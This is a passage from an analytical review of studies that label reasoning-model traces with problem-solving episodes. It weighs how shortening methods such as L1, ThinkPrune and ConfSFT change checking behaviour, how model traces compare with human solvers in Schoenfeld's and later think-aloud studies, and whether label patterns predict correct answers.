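Li, Fan and colleagues then used their mutual-information score to find label patterns that the shortened responses had lost. For L1, the highest-scoring pattern was Analyze → Verify → Analyze (0.376), in which the model draws an inference, checks something and then continues its analysis. Verify → Analyze → Verify was second (0.249).

ThinkPrune's top pattern was the same, but its score was only 0.151. All ten of its listed patterns contain Verify. The top pattern for Arora and Zanette's model was Monitor → Explore, with a score of 0.104, and only three of its ten listed patterns contain Verify. Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that L1 lost its checking loops, while Arora and Zanette's method preserved more of the original structure.

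Shortening alone would remove some of these patterns. This effect can be estimated by assuming that a pattern is equally common per token before and after training and that every response has its model's average length. The score then has a maximum that depends only on how much shorter the responses became.

| | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in length | 75% | 59% | 46% |
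| Highest published score | 0.376 | 0.151 | 0.104 |
| Maximum from shortening alone | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Response length alone would rank the methods in the order that Li, Fan and colleagues found. The published scores are higher than the length-based estimates, but picking the top ten from more than 400 possible patterns of two or three labels favours patterns that scored high by chance. Variation in response length could also raise the maximum score. L1's top score is so far above its estimate that these effects probably don't explain it. The case that they don't explain the other two models' scores is weaker.

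Even L1's result may add little information beyond the episode shares, since its smaller Verify and Analyze shares would by themselves make patterns of those labels rarer.

### A different starting point

Aggarwal and Welleck trained L1 from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other researchers had already produced from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by reinforcement learning. That earlier training had shortened the average response from 10,355 tokens to 5,914 on the four benchmarks that Hou and colleagues used. ThinkARM's comparison of L1 with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B therefore combines the effects of two rounds of training, and only the second had a length target.

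The same problem may affect ThinkPrune. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) evaluated two ThinkPrune models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and one from DeepScaleR. The name "ThinkPrune (1.5B)" in the ThinkARM table could refer to either.

L1's 40,000 training problems came partly from Omni-MATH, the benchmark from which Li, Fan and colleagues took their 100 problems. L1 may therefore have been trained on some of those 100, and a model might need less analysis and checking for a problem it was trained on.

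The length of L1's traces also depends on the number of tokens specified in the prompt. In their case study, Li, Fan and colleagues do not report this number or how many problems were solved by the models trained to reason more briefly.

### Training on confidence instead of length

Hosseini and colleagues shortened traces without rewarding brevity. They had noticed that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. On AIME 2024 problems, Nemotron-Nano-8B wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 95 percent, and the extra text did little to improve accuracy on average.

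Their method, ConfSFT, has four steps:

1. The model writes ordinary traces for a set of training problems.
2. The researchers stop each trace just before a "Wait" and prompt the model for its current answer.
3. They calculate confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its confidence is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 percent.
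4. They train the model to predict this percentage from the trace up to that point.

The training target contains only the percentage, so the model gets no direct reward for stopping early. Hosseini and colleagues repeat the process with traces from the updated model. In normal use, the trained model does not output its confidence.

Average token use fell by 10 to 19 percent across the four models, over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The headline figure of "up to 25%" comes from Qwen3-4B on grade-school problems, where its accuracy fell from 94.8 to 94.5 percent. Average accuracy changed by at most about one point for every model. Losses on individual benchmarks were sometimes larger. For example, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell 2.9 points on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±2.3.

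The token savings seem to depend on the link between confidence and the state of the trace. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence percentages among the training examples, the savings disappeared. Token use stayed the same for Gemma-4-E2B and rose by 4 percent for Nemotron-Nano-8B.

They then used the BERT classifier they trained on ThinkARM labels to compare episode shares before and after training. They describe the changes under ConfSFT as slight and show their sizes in a heat map, without percentages in the text. L1-Max, ThinkPrune and On-Policy SFT, which trains a model on its own short, correct solutions, changed the shares much more.

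The classifier's kappa of 0.754 corresponds to about 80 percent agreement with GPT-5's labels, if chance agreement was similar to that in the gold set. GPT-5 matched human labels on 86 percent of the gold set, so if the two models' errors were independent, the classifier would match human labels on only about 70 percent of sentences. The classifier's test sentences also came from the same models and problems as its training sentences, so it could be less accurate on new models.

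The classifier is given only the current sentence and the one before it, and may miss checks written as plain calculations. If it makes the same errors at the same rates before and after training, those errors can only shrink the measured change in shares, so the true changes under ConfSFT could be somewhat larger than measured. This wouldn't explain the contrast with the other methods, since the same classifier labelled their output.

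### How much of the contrast comes from length

Li, Fan and colleagues argue that methods that shorten responses by similar amounts can change reasoning in very different ways. In their comparison, however, L1's responses were less than half as long as those of Arora and Zanette's model, so the reductions were not similar.

The overall change in episode shares is also larger for models whose reasoning was shortened more. To match the original model's episode shares, 13.6% of L1's tokens would need a different label, compared with 11.8% for ThinkPrune and 6.2% for Arora and Zanette's model. Hosseini and colleagues also use this measure.

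Aggarwal and Welleck provide more direct evidence, because they varied output length within a single model, L1. Words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent, relative to length, in L1's 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token outputs, while most words associated with exploration were less frequent in the longer outputs. The ThinkARM data fit this pattern, with less Verify and more Explore in L1's outputs than in the much longer outputs of the original model. Models trained to reason within a tight budget may drop checking first, regardless of the training method.

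Length doesn't fully explain the changes, because Explore's share doesn't move steadily in one direction as responses get shorter. It falls to 8.8 percent in Arora and Zanette's model, then rises to 10.7 percent in ThinkPrune and 15.1 percent in L1. These differences are large enough to suggest that the training method has an effect, although L1's different starting point could also be responsible.

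The results for On-Policy SFT may be stronger evidence. On AIME 2025, On-Policy SFT shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 14.0 percent and ConfSFT shortened them by 14.3 percent, yet Hosseini and colleagues report large changes in episode shares for On-Policy SFT and slight ones for ConfSFT. If they compared episodes in these same two models, response length cannot explain the difference. But they used public versions of the earlier methods where these existed, and those versions may have shortened responses by much more.

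ConfSFT's small cuts also make its slight changes difficult to interpret. A 10 percent cut could in principle have removed nearly all of a typical reasoning model's checking. The results make that very unlikely, but they don't rule out a milder preference for cutting checks. If L1's tendency to cut Verify faster than other text had built up evenly as its responses shrank, its Verify share would have fallen only from 11.4 to 11.0 percent after the first 10 percent of the cut, which is also a slight change.

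Comparing the methods at equal lengths would help settle the question. Researchers could have L1 answer the same problems at several lengths and label the responses. They could also use the version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from ThinkPrune's first stage, which had a 4,000-token limit. It averaged 5,232 tokens on Hou and colleagues' benchmarks, close to the 5,312 that Arora and Zanette's model averaged in the ThinkARM data.

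## How model sequences compare with those of human solvers

Li, Zhang and colleagues write that the label transitions in DeepSeek-R1's responses show "a strong alignment with human behaviors". They base this only on sentences from DeepSeek-R1, so the human data for the comparison has to come from other research, and Schoenfeld's own recordings are the obvious place to start.

### What Schoenfeld's solvers did

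One timeline in Schoenfeld's 1992 chapter shows two students who read a problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it for the full twenty minutes, despite clear evidence that they were making no progress. He coded everything after the reading as exploration.

In slides for a talk, Schoenfeld describes what appears to be the same session. The students had to place three points on a circle to make the triangle with the largest area, and justify their answer. They correctly guessed that the triangle "should probably be equilateral" and began to calculate its area. Twenty minutes later, Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help them, and they couldn't say. Even a correct calculation could not have justified their guess, because the area of one triangle does not show that every other triangle is smaller.

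Roughly 60 percent of the attempts in Schoenfeld's collection went this way. He points out that a wrong first decision guarantees failure unless the solver reverses it. He also notes that students rarely behave like this on routine exercises, where the context tells them which technique to use. In a test on quadratic equations, for example, they know they will need the quadratic formula.

The mathematician in the chapter spent more than half of his time trying to make sense of a difficult two-part problem. He explored in a structured way and started carrying out a solution only when he was sure of the direction. He thought of plenty of approaches that would have led nowhere, but he dropped them when they didn't seem to be working.

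Students could learn to change direction. After Schoenfeld's problem-solving course, fewer than 20 percent of attempts started quickly and never changed direction. The pair who abandoned eight and a half minutes of computation had taken the course, and he considers their attempt typical of attempts made after it. Students spent about a third of class time working in small groups while he questioned them, and they took most of a semester to start discussing his questions among themselves before he asked them.

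These figures are rough. The 60 percent figure comes from a collection that includes both high school and college students, so some of the drop could come from comparing different people. Schoenfeld reports that students also solved more problems after the course, but the chapter doesn't say how many more. The chapter's description of an expert is based on a single timeline.

Later researchers used Schoenfeld's episodes to look more closely at monitoring. In *Patterns of Metacognitive Behavior During Mathematics Problem-Solving in a Dynamic Geometry Environment*, Kuzle studied two trainee teachers who worked individually on three unfamiliar geometry problems with Geometer's Sketchpad, a program for constructing figures. In her dissertation on the same subject, Kuzle (2011) found metacognitive activity in every episode. While reading and analysing, the trainees monitored their work by making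 sense of the problem, drawing a diagram and considering which approaches might help. In the later episodes, they decided which knowledge and strategies to use.

Kuzle's definition of monitoring is much broader than ThinkARM's Monitor label. She counts drawing a diagram as monitoring when it helps the solver make sense of a problem, but the ThinkARM guidebook classes drawing a diagram as Implement. The share of a model's trace labelled Monitor therefore can't be compared with the amount of monitoring she observed.

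### Setting model traces beside the timelines

The mathematician spent over half of his time on analysis and structured exploration. In the ThinkARM study, DeepSeek-R1 used about 40 percent of its tokens on Analyze and Explore together. These figures are fairly close but not directly comparable, because the mathematician did this work before he committed to a solution. A model's Analyze sentences can occur anywhere in its response, because a deduction between two calculations counts as Analyze. Labelling the mathematician's work sentence by sentence would probably identify some Analyze in his implementation too, which would raise his figure further.

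The steps after exploration are harder to compare, because much of the apparent difference comes from the labelling rules. On Schoenfeld's graph, nothing follows the students' exploration because they ran out of time, whereas DeepSeek-R1 often moved from Explore to Analyze.

Suppose an annotator used the ThinkARM guidebook on the students with the triangle, Schoenfeld's example of poor control. The students' guess that the triangle should probably be equilateral would be Explore, because it is tentative. Their next remark, that they have to divide the circle into three equal arcs, would be Plan or Analyze. Nearly everything after that would be Implement, because they were calculating an area. The labels would make the attempt look quite orderly, with an idea, a next step and a long stretch of execution, and hardly any exploration.

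The most important transitions for Schoenfeld's argument are returns to an earlier activity, because the mathematician and the students who had taken the course were willing to abandon an approach. In a model's trace, a transition such as Verify → Explore could reflect the same kind of decision, but it also occurs when the model only rejects one number and suggests another.

The closest equivalent to Schoenfeld's 60 percent would be the proportion of traces that keep to a failing approach until the end. The paragraph labels in the SAT study could help to count these traces, because the Explore label applies only to paragraphs that look for a new way to solve the whole problem. But harder problems would be a better test, because SAT questions are only moderately difficult and DeepSeek-R1's first approach presumably often worked, leaving no reason to look for another.

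The chapter gives no figure for human checking to compare with the 9 to 12 percent of tokens that open reasoning models used on Verify. More recent research on other kinds of problems provides better evidence.

### The claim of human likeness

The SAT study shows that annotators could apply all seven labels to DeepSeek-R1's writing. Alignment with human behaviour is a stronger claim, because it concerns the order of the activities and needs a human sequence for comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues report no human transcripts labelled with their guidebook. They support the claim with the model's own transition matrix, in which, for example, Implement often follows Plan.

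A textbook solution would often follow the same order. The SAT question bank includes a step-by-step solution for every question, so Li, Zhang and colleagues could have labelled the 38 that correspond to DeepSeek-R1's responses. If the same transitions were common in both the solutions and the responses, this would be evidence that the model solves problems in a sensible order, but not that it works like a person still looking for the answer.

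People are often less orderly than this. Schoenfeld describes a 1979 experiment by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, who gave people a map of an imaginary city and more errands than they could finish in a day. Their planning was largely opportunistic, in that a decision about the first few errands could reveal a constraint on the later ones, and working out a detail could suggest a completely different plan. A transition matrix for these people might have many steps back to Plan from other activities, so a strong forward sequence could be a sign that a solver works differently from them.

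The choice of questions makes the claim even harder to assess. SAT questions test a known list of skills, and many are probably routine exercises for a model trained on a lot of mathematics, whereas Schoenfeld used unfamiliar problems. It would be fairer to compare the model with students who already know how to solve the SAT questions.

Any test of alignment also needs a standard for how closely the sequences must match. Suppose people move from Explore to Analyze 40 percent of the time, to Implement 40 percent and to another Explore sentence 20 percent, while a model's figures are 60, 20 and 20 percent. A fifth of the model's steps from Explore would have to change for the two to match. Whether that is a large difference depends on how much people differ from one another. If students and mathematicians were 30 percentage points apart on the same measure, the model's difference would be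 within the human range.

### People and models on the same problems

A direct comparison would use Schoenfeld's episodes to label how people and models solve the same mathematics problems. None of the studies described so far does this. The closest study, *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025), used different problems and a different set of labels.

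The researchers wrote 30 problems that require no specialist knowledge. Ten are story problems, in which the solver extracts values from a description and calculates an answer. These are the only ones much like school mathematics. Another ten ask for a diagnosis and a solution, and the last ten are case analyses, which involve several people's interests and have no single correct answer.

The human solvers were recruited online and thought aloud while solving between 1 and 13 problems each. After exclusions, 1,346 transcripts from 236 people remained. Fifteen text models each produced one trace per problem, for a total of 450. Qwen3-32B and three of the R1-Distill models were also in the ThinkARM study.

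GPT-4.1 searched each trace for 28 "cognitive elements" and scored each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. Several elements can apply to the same passage, unlike the episode labels. Some elements are activities, such as verification, which is close to the Verify label. Another activity, evaluation, is judging whether the whole attempt is on track and whether to continue it, which is closer to what Schoenfeld called control than the Monitor label is. Other elements, such as logical coherence, are properties of the reasoning.

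Every element found in the human transcripts also appeared in the model traces. Like the SAT study's finding that the episode labels fit a model's text, this is weak evidence that models and people are alike. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces. Sequential organisation (putting steps in an order that matters) scored 67 percent higher in models. People scored 22 percent higher on context awareness (responding to the circumstances and the other people involved) and 7.5 percent higher on self-awareness, which includes assessing one's own knowledge and abilities.

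One of the diagnosis problems shows where some of this difference comes from. The solver has to imagine feeling hurt by a close friend who takes a day or two to answer texts. One participant explained that quick replies mattered to them because they found them reassuring. Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, referred to "the situation the user described" and analysed it from outside. Both concluded that the friends had different communication styles. A problem about tangent circles would give people far less opportunity to talk about themselves.

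#### How firm the differences are

The difference in self-awareness is small enough to depend on the length adjustment, which was:

adjusted score = score × log 368 / log(words in the trace)

The median length was 326 words for human transcripts, 475 for model traces, and 368 for all traces together. Adjusting for length would therefore change a score of 1 to about 1.02 in a typical human transcript and 0.96 in a typical model trace. That raises the human score by about 6.5 percent relative to the model's, which is nearly all of the reported gap. The larger difference in context awareness doesn't have this problem.

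People also answered correctly less often than the models did. GPT-4.1 judged 507 of 1,343 human answers (38 percent) correct, while the published averages imply that about 80 percent of the models' answers were correct. Comparing all the human transcripts with all the model traces therefore partly compares wrong answers with correct ones.

The table separates correct from incorrect model answers. Three of the figures for incorrect answers (self-awareness, context awareness and logical coherence) come from subtracting the published differences between correct and incorrect traces from the figures for correct answers.

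| Element, adjusted score | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluation | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Self-awareness | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Context awareness | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.77 |

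Among correct answers, models showed slightly more self-awareness than people. People showed more overall because of the incorrect answers, in which they sometimes said they were not good at this type of problem. People also showed more context awareness, whether or not they were right.

Models checked and backtracked more than people in correct solutions, but less in incorrect ones. These averages combine three types of problem, and models checked much less on the case analyses. If models also got more of those wrong, the type of problem could explain part of the pattern, so the averages alone don't show that models fail because they stop checking.

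People and models differ most clearly in logical coherence. People's incorrect answers were much less coherent than their correct ones, while models' incorrect answers were almost as coherent as their correct ones. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models may write locally consistent text by default, even when their reasoning is failing. A model's episodes could likewise follow an orderly sequence even when its reasoning is failing.

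Correctness on the less structured problems is partly a matter of taste, so it should be interpreted with some caution. GPT-4.1 compared each answer with a reference answer by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counted it as correct if it was at least as good. A spoken answer that rambles towards a reasonable conclusion might do badly in that comparison.

#### Checking depends on the problem

The most useful result for mathematics is that models' behaviour changed more than people's between the story problems and the case analyses. Models' verification score fell by 0.76 and their evaluation score by 0.72, compared with 0.16 and 0.08 for people. Models also focused less on managing their goals in the case analyses, whereas people focused on this slightly more.

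Models scored 0.26 higher than people on verification overall. If the gap on the diagnosis problems was between the gaps on the other two types, it would have been about 0.5 to 0.7 on the story problems and close to zero on the case analyses. The models probably checked much more than people on the problems most like mathematics, but this does not extend to reasoning in general.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues propose that models check where an answer can be recomputed because developers trained them on problems with verifiable answers, and that people monitor more as uncertainty increases. The first claim fits the results well, but the second is less certain. On the case analyses, people's scores rose slightly for goal management and self-awareness but fell slightly for verification and evaluation. Their scores rose much more for context awareness and strategy selection (choosing an approach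 that suits the task), but models' scores for both rose even more.

#### Where a solution begins

Li, Kargupta and colleagues also studied the order of the elements. Their main finding is that models most often begin constructing a solution before they have represented the problem, which seems similar to what Schoenfeld's students did. This finding comes from a much larger collection of model traces that has no matching human transcripts. There, 36 percent of the traces on algorithmic problems and 45 percent of those on diagnosis problems began with forward chaining, or working from known facts towards the goal. Forward chaining was the most common first element, but most traces began with something else.

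The contrast is weaker on the 30 shared problems. On the case analyses, the typical human and model sequences each have seven elements, share five of them, and begin with logical coherence. On story problems, the sequences most associated with correct answers begin with forward chaining for both people and models, so starting work immediately may be a good choice when the method is obvious. Schoenfeld's mathematician had good reason to wait because he did not know how to solve his problem.

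### Speech, silence and time

Schoenfeld measured activity in minutes, and the ThinkARM study measured it in tokens. Because a model has to generate every token, a label's share of the tokens is a reasonable guide to its share of the computation. The number of words a person says is a much poorer guide to the time they spend. The mathematician took a few seconds to say that he didn't know exactly where to start, then spent two minutes on analysis. Those two minutes take up 10 percent of a twenty-minute timeline, even if he barely spoke.

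Recordings of human solvers don't capture all of their thinking. Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge that people tend not to mention steps they have practised many times, which could explain why most of the elements in their study were less common in human transcripts. Experts may also leave out more than novices. A mathematician may imagine an approach, see that it fails and drop it without saying anything, while a student spends several minutes calculating before reaching the same conclusion.

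Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked people to think aloud while playing an arithmetic game and used a voice detector to prompt anyone who went quiet. They still had to exclude 1,240 of 6,400 trials (19 percent) because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. The people in those trials were presumably often thinking about the game without saying so.

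Spoken and written reasoning also differ in style. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and supply the next remark in recordings of ten students solving chemistry problems (630 remarks in total). GPT-4.1's remarks were longer than the students' and followed much more closely from what came before. When one student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a step-by-step solution. GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model and was imitating a student, so the study doesn't show how a trace from DeepSeek-R1 would compare. It does suggest that asking a model to talk like a novice is a poor substitute for recording one.

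Speech divides less naturally into sentences than writing does. The human transcript about the slow-texting friend runs several thoughts together without punctuation because software transcribed it. If an annotator gave each sentence one label, the results would depend on where the software placed the full stops.

It also isn't clear which people a model should be compared with. A reasoning model may know more mathematics than Schoenfeld's students but still lack a method for a particular olympiad problem. If the model finds a problem easy and a student doesn't, their timelines will differ, even if they would behave similarly on problems that each found equally hard. A study could match attempts by success rate, comparing a model on problems it solves half the time with people on problems they solve half the time. That would lose the advantage of using identical problems, so a good study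 would probably need both comparisons.

### What a matched study would require

Wurgaft and colleagues showed that collecting the human data for such a study is feasible. They used the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a player can multiply all four. Participants had three minutes for each of ten problems. After exclusions, the researchers had 4,947 spoken trials from 541 people, and they believe the experiment is the largest think-aloud study to date.

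They coded the transcripts as search graphs instead of episodes. Each point on a graph is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation. A player who starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 and says "three plus four is seven" moves to the set 1, 2 and 7. If she then says "no, three times four", she returns to the start and a second branch is added, to 1, 2 and 12. The graph therefore shows explicitly when a player returns to an earlier position, which a reader would have to guess from a sequence of episode labels.

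A language model coded each transcript by writing a short program, and software checked the resulting graph for mistakes such as incorrect arithmetic. Of the seven models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most closely with human coders. Two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand, taking just over eight hours each on average. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude finished it in under two hours for $74. The recordings cost far more, with base payments to the 700 people recruited coming to about $4,400.

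The automatic coding was good, but all seven models agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two coders agreed with each other. For the best models, the distributions of agreement overlapped substantially. The ThinkARM study lacks this comparison.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether thinking aloud changed the results by asking 60 people to play without it. Those who thought aloud averaged 125 seconds per trial and solved 49 percent of the problems, while those who did not averaged 118 seconds and solved 53 percent of the same problems. The difference in time was statistically significant, but the difference in success narrowly wasn't. Problems that were hard for one group were also hard for the other, which suggests that speaking slowed people down without greatly changing how they solved the problems.

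The players who failed at the Game of 24 tried more operations than those who succeeded, whereas Schoenfeld's students had stayed with one approach. A failed combination in the Game of 24 is obvious within seconds, while a long calculation of a triangle's area can seem productive until someone asks what it is for. The choice of task therefore affects which human behaviour a model appears to resemble, and the Game of 24 would be a poor test of whether models abandon an unproductive approach.

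A study with Schoenfeld's episodes would need longer, unfamiliar problems that people can understand without advanced mathematics, such as the triangle problem. The wording or the numbers should be new, because well-known problems and their solutions could be in a model's training data. If the study used 38 problems, as many as the SAT study, and 30 people attempted each one, it would produce 1,140 recordings, less than a quarter as many as the Game of 24 study.

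Annotators would then have to label some of the speech by hand, because GPT-5's agreement with people on the ThinkARM gold set is weak evidence of how well it would label unpunctuated conversation. The recordings should also keep the time of each remark, so that researchers can calculate a person's episode shares in both words and seconds. A large difference between the two would show that a comparison with a model's tokens depends heavily on the unit.

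## Whether episode labels predict a correct answer

If a pattern of labels could identify traces that were going wrong, it could help a system choose among several attempts at a problem or stop a poor attempt early. Li, Fan and colleagues looked for such patterns by fitting a statistical model to the labels of 500 traces and checking which features were associated with a correct answer.

### The ThinkARM regression

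The traces came from five open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, QwQ-32B, and the reasoning versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. Li, Fan and colleagues call the traces a stratified sample, but five models and 100 problems give exactly 500 responses, so the sample probably includes every response.

They described each trace with 75 numbers. Three concern length (total tokens, thinking tokens, and thinking tokens as a share of the total), eight are the episode shares, and 64 count the transitions between each ordered pair of labels, including pairs such as Implement → Implement. A logistic regression then turns these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct:

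p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + ... + w₇₅x₇₅))

Each x is a feature, each w is that feature's coefficient, and b is a constant. Li, Fan and colleagues measured every feature in standard deviations from its average, which puts the coefficients on a common scale. Fitting means finding the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(|w₁| + ... + |w₇₅|)

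Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The first part grows when the regression assigns a low probability to the true outcome. The second part is the L1 penalty, also called the Lasso, which grows in proportion to the absolute size of each coefficient. A feature that improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty gets a coefficient of exactly zero, which removes it from the model. If two features carry much the same information, the regression tends to keep only one, and a slightly different sample could change which one it keeps.

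Fifty features survived. The table shows the four largest coefficients in each direction.

| Feature | Coefficient | One standard deviation more multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Explore → Monitor | +0.41 | 1.51 |
| Explore → Analyze | +0.31 | 1.36 |
| Monitor → Analyze | +0.28 | 1.32 |
| Read → Verify | +0.27 | 1.31 |
| Explore share | −0.54 | 0.58 |
| Explore → Verify | −0.45 | 0.64 |
| Explore → Answer | −0.41 | 0.66 |
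| Total length | −0.36 | 0.70 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the coefficient. Suppose the regression gives a trace a 60 percent chance of being correct, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. With every other feature held fixed, increasing Explore → Monitor transitions by one standard deviation would raise the odds to 2.26 and the chance to 69 percent. Increasing Explore text by one standard deviation would instead lower the odds to 0.87 and the chance to 47 percent. Li, Fan and colleagues don't report the standard deviations, so we can't tell how many extra transitions or tokens this involves.

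A trace that explores more will usually have more of both. If both rose by one standard deviation, their coefficients would nearly cancel, and the chance of a correct answer would fall only to 57 percent.

Li, Fan and colleagues interpret the coefficients as showing that exploration is a branching point. They say successful traces move from a tentative idea to monitoring or fresh analysis, while unsuccessful ones "continue execution or terminate prematurely after exploration". The coefficient for Explore → Answer supports the claim about premature termination. But Explore → Implement, the transition that would show continued execution, is missing from the full list of surviving features, so its coefficient was zero.

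They also interpret Read → Verify and Answer → Verify (+0.22) as signs of checking near the beginning and end of a trace. But the features don't record where a transition occurs, and models also reread the problem and give provisional answers in the middle of traces.

### Association and prediction

These coefficients describe the 500 traces used to calculate them. Predicting whether the answers in new traces are correct is a harder test. Li, Fan and colleagues describe no split into training and test data and report no accuracy on either new traces or the original 500. They also don't say how many of the 500 answers were correct. If 80 percent were, guessing "correct" every time would be right 80 percent of the time without using the labels.

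With this many features, a good fit to the original data would be weak evidence that the features predict correctness. If all 75 were random numbers and half the answers were correct, the regression would still classify roughly 65 percent of the 500 original traces correctly by fitting chance patterns, but only about 50 percent of new traces.

The L1 penalty is meant to limit this problem, but Li, Fan and colleagues set λ to 2, which is weak compared with a sum over 500 traces. With that penalty, a single column of random numbers would get a nonzero coefficient about four times in five, so the fact that 50 of the 75 features got one is no evidence that all 50 matter.

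The published coefficients also lack margins of error. In an ordinary logistic regression on 500 independent traces, the 95 percent margin would be at least ±0.18, and wider for features that overlap. Of the 50 surviving coefficients, 31 are 0.18 or smaller in absolute value. This comparison is only a rough guide because the published regression used a penalty, but the strongest coefficients are much more likely to replicate than the weaker ones.

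Li, Fan and colleagues present the regression as a "diagnostic" case study, and the abstract of the ACL version keeps that word. They define a coefficient as an association under the fitted model, which is fair. Elsewhere they go further, calling the features "predictive" and suggesting that developers might improve reasoning by shaping these patterns during training or use. That suggestion would require evidence that the patterns help cause correct answers, and the coefficients could have arisen in several other ways.

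### Other explanations for the coefficients

Problem difficulty is the most obvious confounder. A hard problem makes a model try more ideas and also makes it more likely to fail. Suppose models solve 90 percent of a set of easy problems, with an Explore share of 5 percent, and 40 percent of an equally large set of hard ones, with an Explore share of 15 percent. Suppose also that, within each set, correct and incorrect traces have the same Explore share. Predicting success when the share is low and failure when it is high would be right 75 percent of the time, but only because the share distinguishes easy problems from hard ones.

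The same could apply to transitions. On a problem with no obvious method, a model may guess a value and test it, which an annotator could label Explore → Verify. Li, Fan and colleagues interpret this transition as checking an idea before developing it properly. It could equally mean that the model had nothing better to try.

Differences between models might also contribute, because the regression has no feature for which model wrote a trace. If one model solved more problems than the others, its habits would look like causes of success. For example, a model's habit of writing "Wait." as a separate sentence could affect the Explore → Monitor coefficient. The annotator's errors on Monitor make that coefficient more uncertain still.

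Each problem probably appears five times, once for each model. A problem that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others, so the 500 traces contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. If both correctness and the values of a feature had a correlation of 0.5 between models, the sample would be worth about 250 independent traces for estimating that feature's coefficient, and the margins of error would be about 40 percent wider.

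The features are also tangled up with one another:

- Transition counts grow with length, even if the model behaves in the same way throughout. Including total length corrects for this only in part. It also makes the length coefficient hard to interpret, since the penalised Implement → Implement count (−0.28) measures length too.
- Episode shares add up to 100 percent, so Explore can't rise unless another label falls. The regression dropped the Analyze and Implement shares, which means that the −0.54 mainly compares exploring with analysing and calculating.
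- A trace that moves from Explore to Monitor three more times must also enter Explore and leave Monitor about three more times. An increase in one transition "with every other feature held fixed" therefore describes a trace that could not exist.

Length may also be linked to failure for a simpler reason. If any traces hit a token limit before giving an answer, they would be long and incorrect however good their reasoning was.

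### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A researcher can remove the effect of difficulty by comparing a model's successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same problem. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, did this for ten reasoning models, with 16 traces per question. They used 300 competition mathematics questions, 50 from each of six difficulty levels, and 198 graduate-level science questions. For every measure, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's value before correlating it with correctness. They excluded questions that a model always or never solved, which left nothing to compare. They also analysed each model separately because they found that models have distinct writing styles that aren't consistently related to accuracy.

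The study tested three measures. Length is the number of characters. Review ratio is the share of the text that rereads, checks, restates or retracts earlier material without moving the solution forward. Failed-step fraction is the share of steps in branches that the model abandoned. For this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph of steps and marked the failed attempts. If four of a graph's 16 steps belong to abandoned attempts, the fraction is 0.25.

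Shorter traces were generally more accurate than longer ones for the same question, which is consistent with the negative length coefficient in the ThinkARM regression. The results for checking conflict: most models were less accurate when they reviewed more (Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics was an exception), but Verify and Monitor shares had positive coefficients in ThinkARM, at +0.21 and +0.16. The two studies measure checking differently, and each ThinkARM coefficient depends on all the other features. Still, three of the five ThinkARM models were also in this study, so the sign for checking may well depend on whether the analysis compares attempts at one question or pools attempts at many questions.

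Failed-step fraction gave the most consistent result. A lower fraction went with higher accuracy for every model, in both mathematics and science.

Feng and colleagues then used the measures to choose answers. They had each model answer each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and the science questions 64 times, and for each question picked the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME, this beat a random choice by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. Because the mathematics correlations came from different problems, the AIME result tests prediction on unseen problems, which the ThinkARM regression does not. The error bars cover variation among the 64 attempts but not the choice of only 30 problems, so the gain could differ noticeably on another competition.

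They call the selection test causal evidence, but it shows only that the measure identifies better traces. It doesn't show why those traces are better, because choosing a trace doesn't change its contents. Their second experiment did change the traces. They took 80 incorrect traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, cut each off after a failed branch, and let the model finish it eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place.

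| Model and branch | Correct with branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what the model writes next. This is plausible, but their experiment used only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. In such traces, the chance of success has on average fallen along the way, so going back to any earlier point would tend to raise it. Deleting a stretch of similar length that wasn't a failed branch would show how much of the improvement from deleting failed branches comes from going back to an earlier point.

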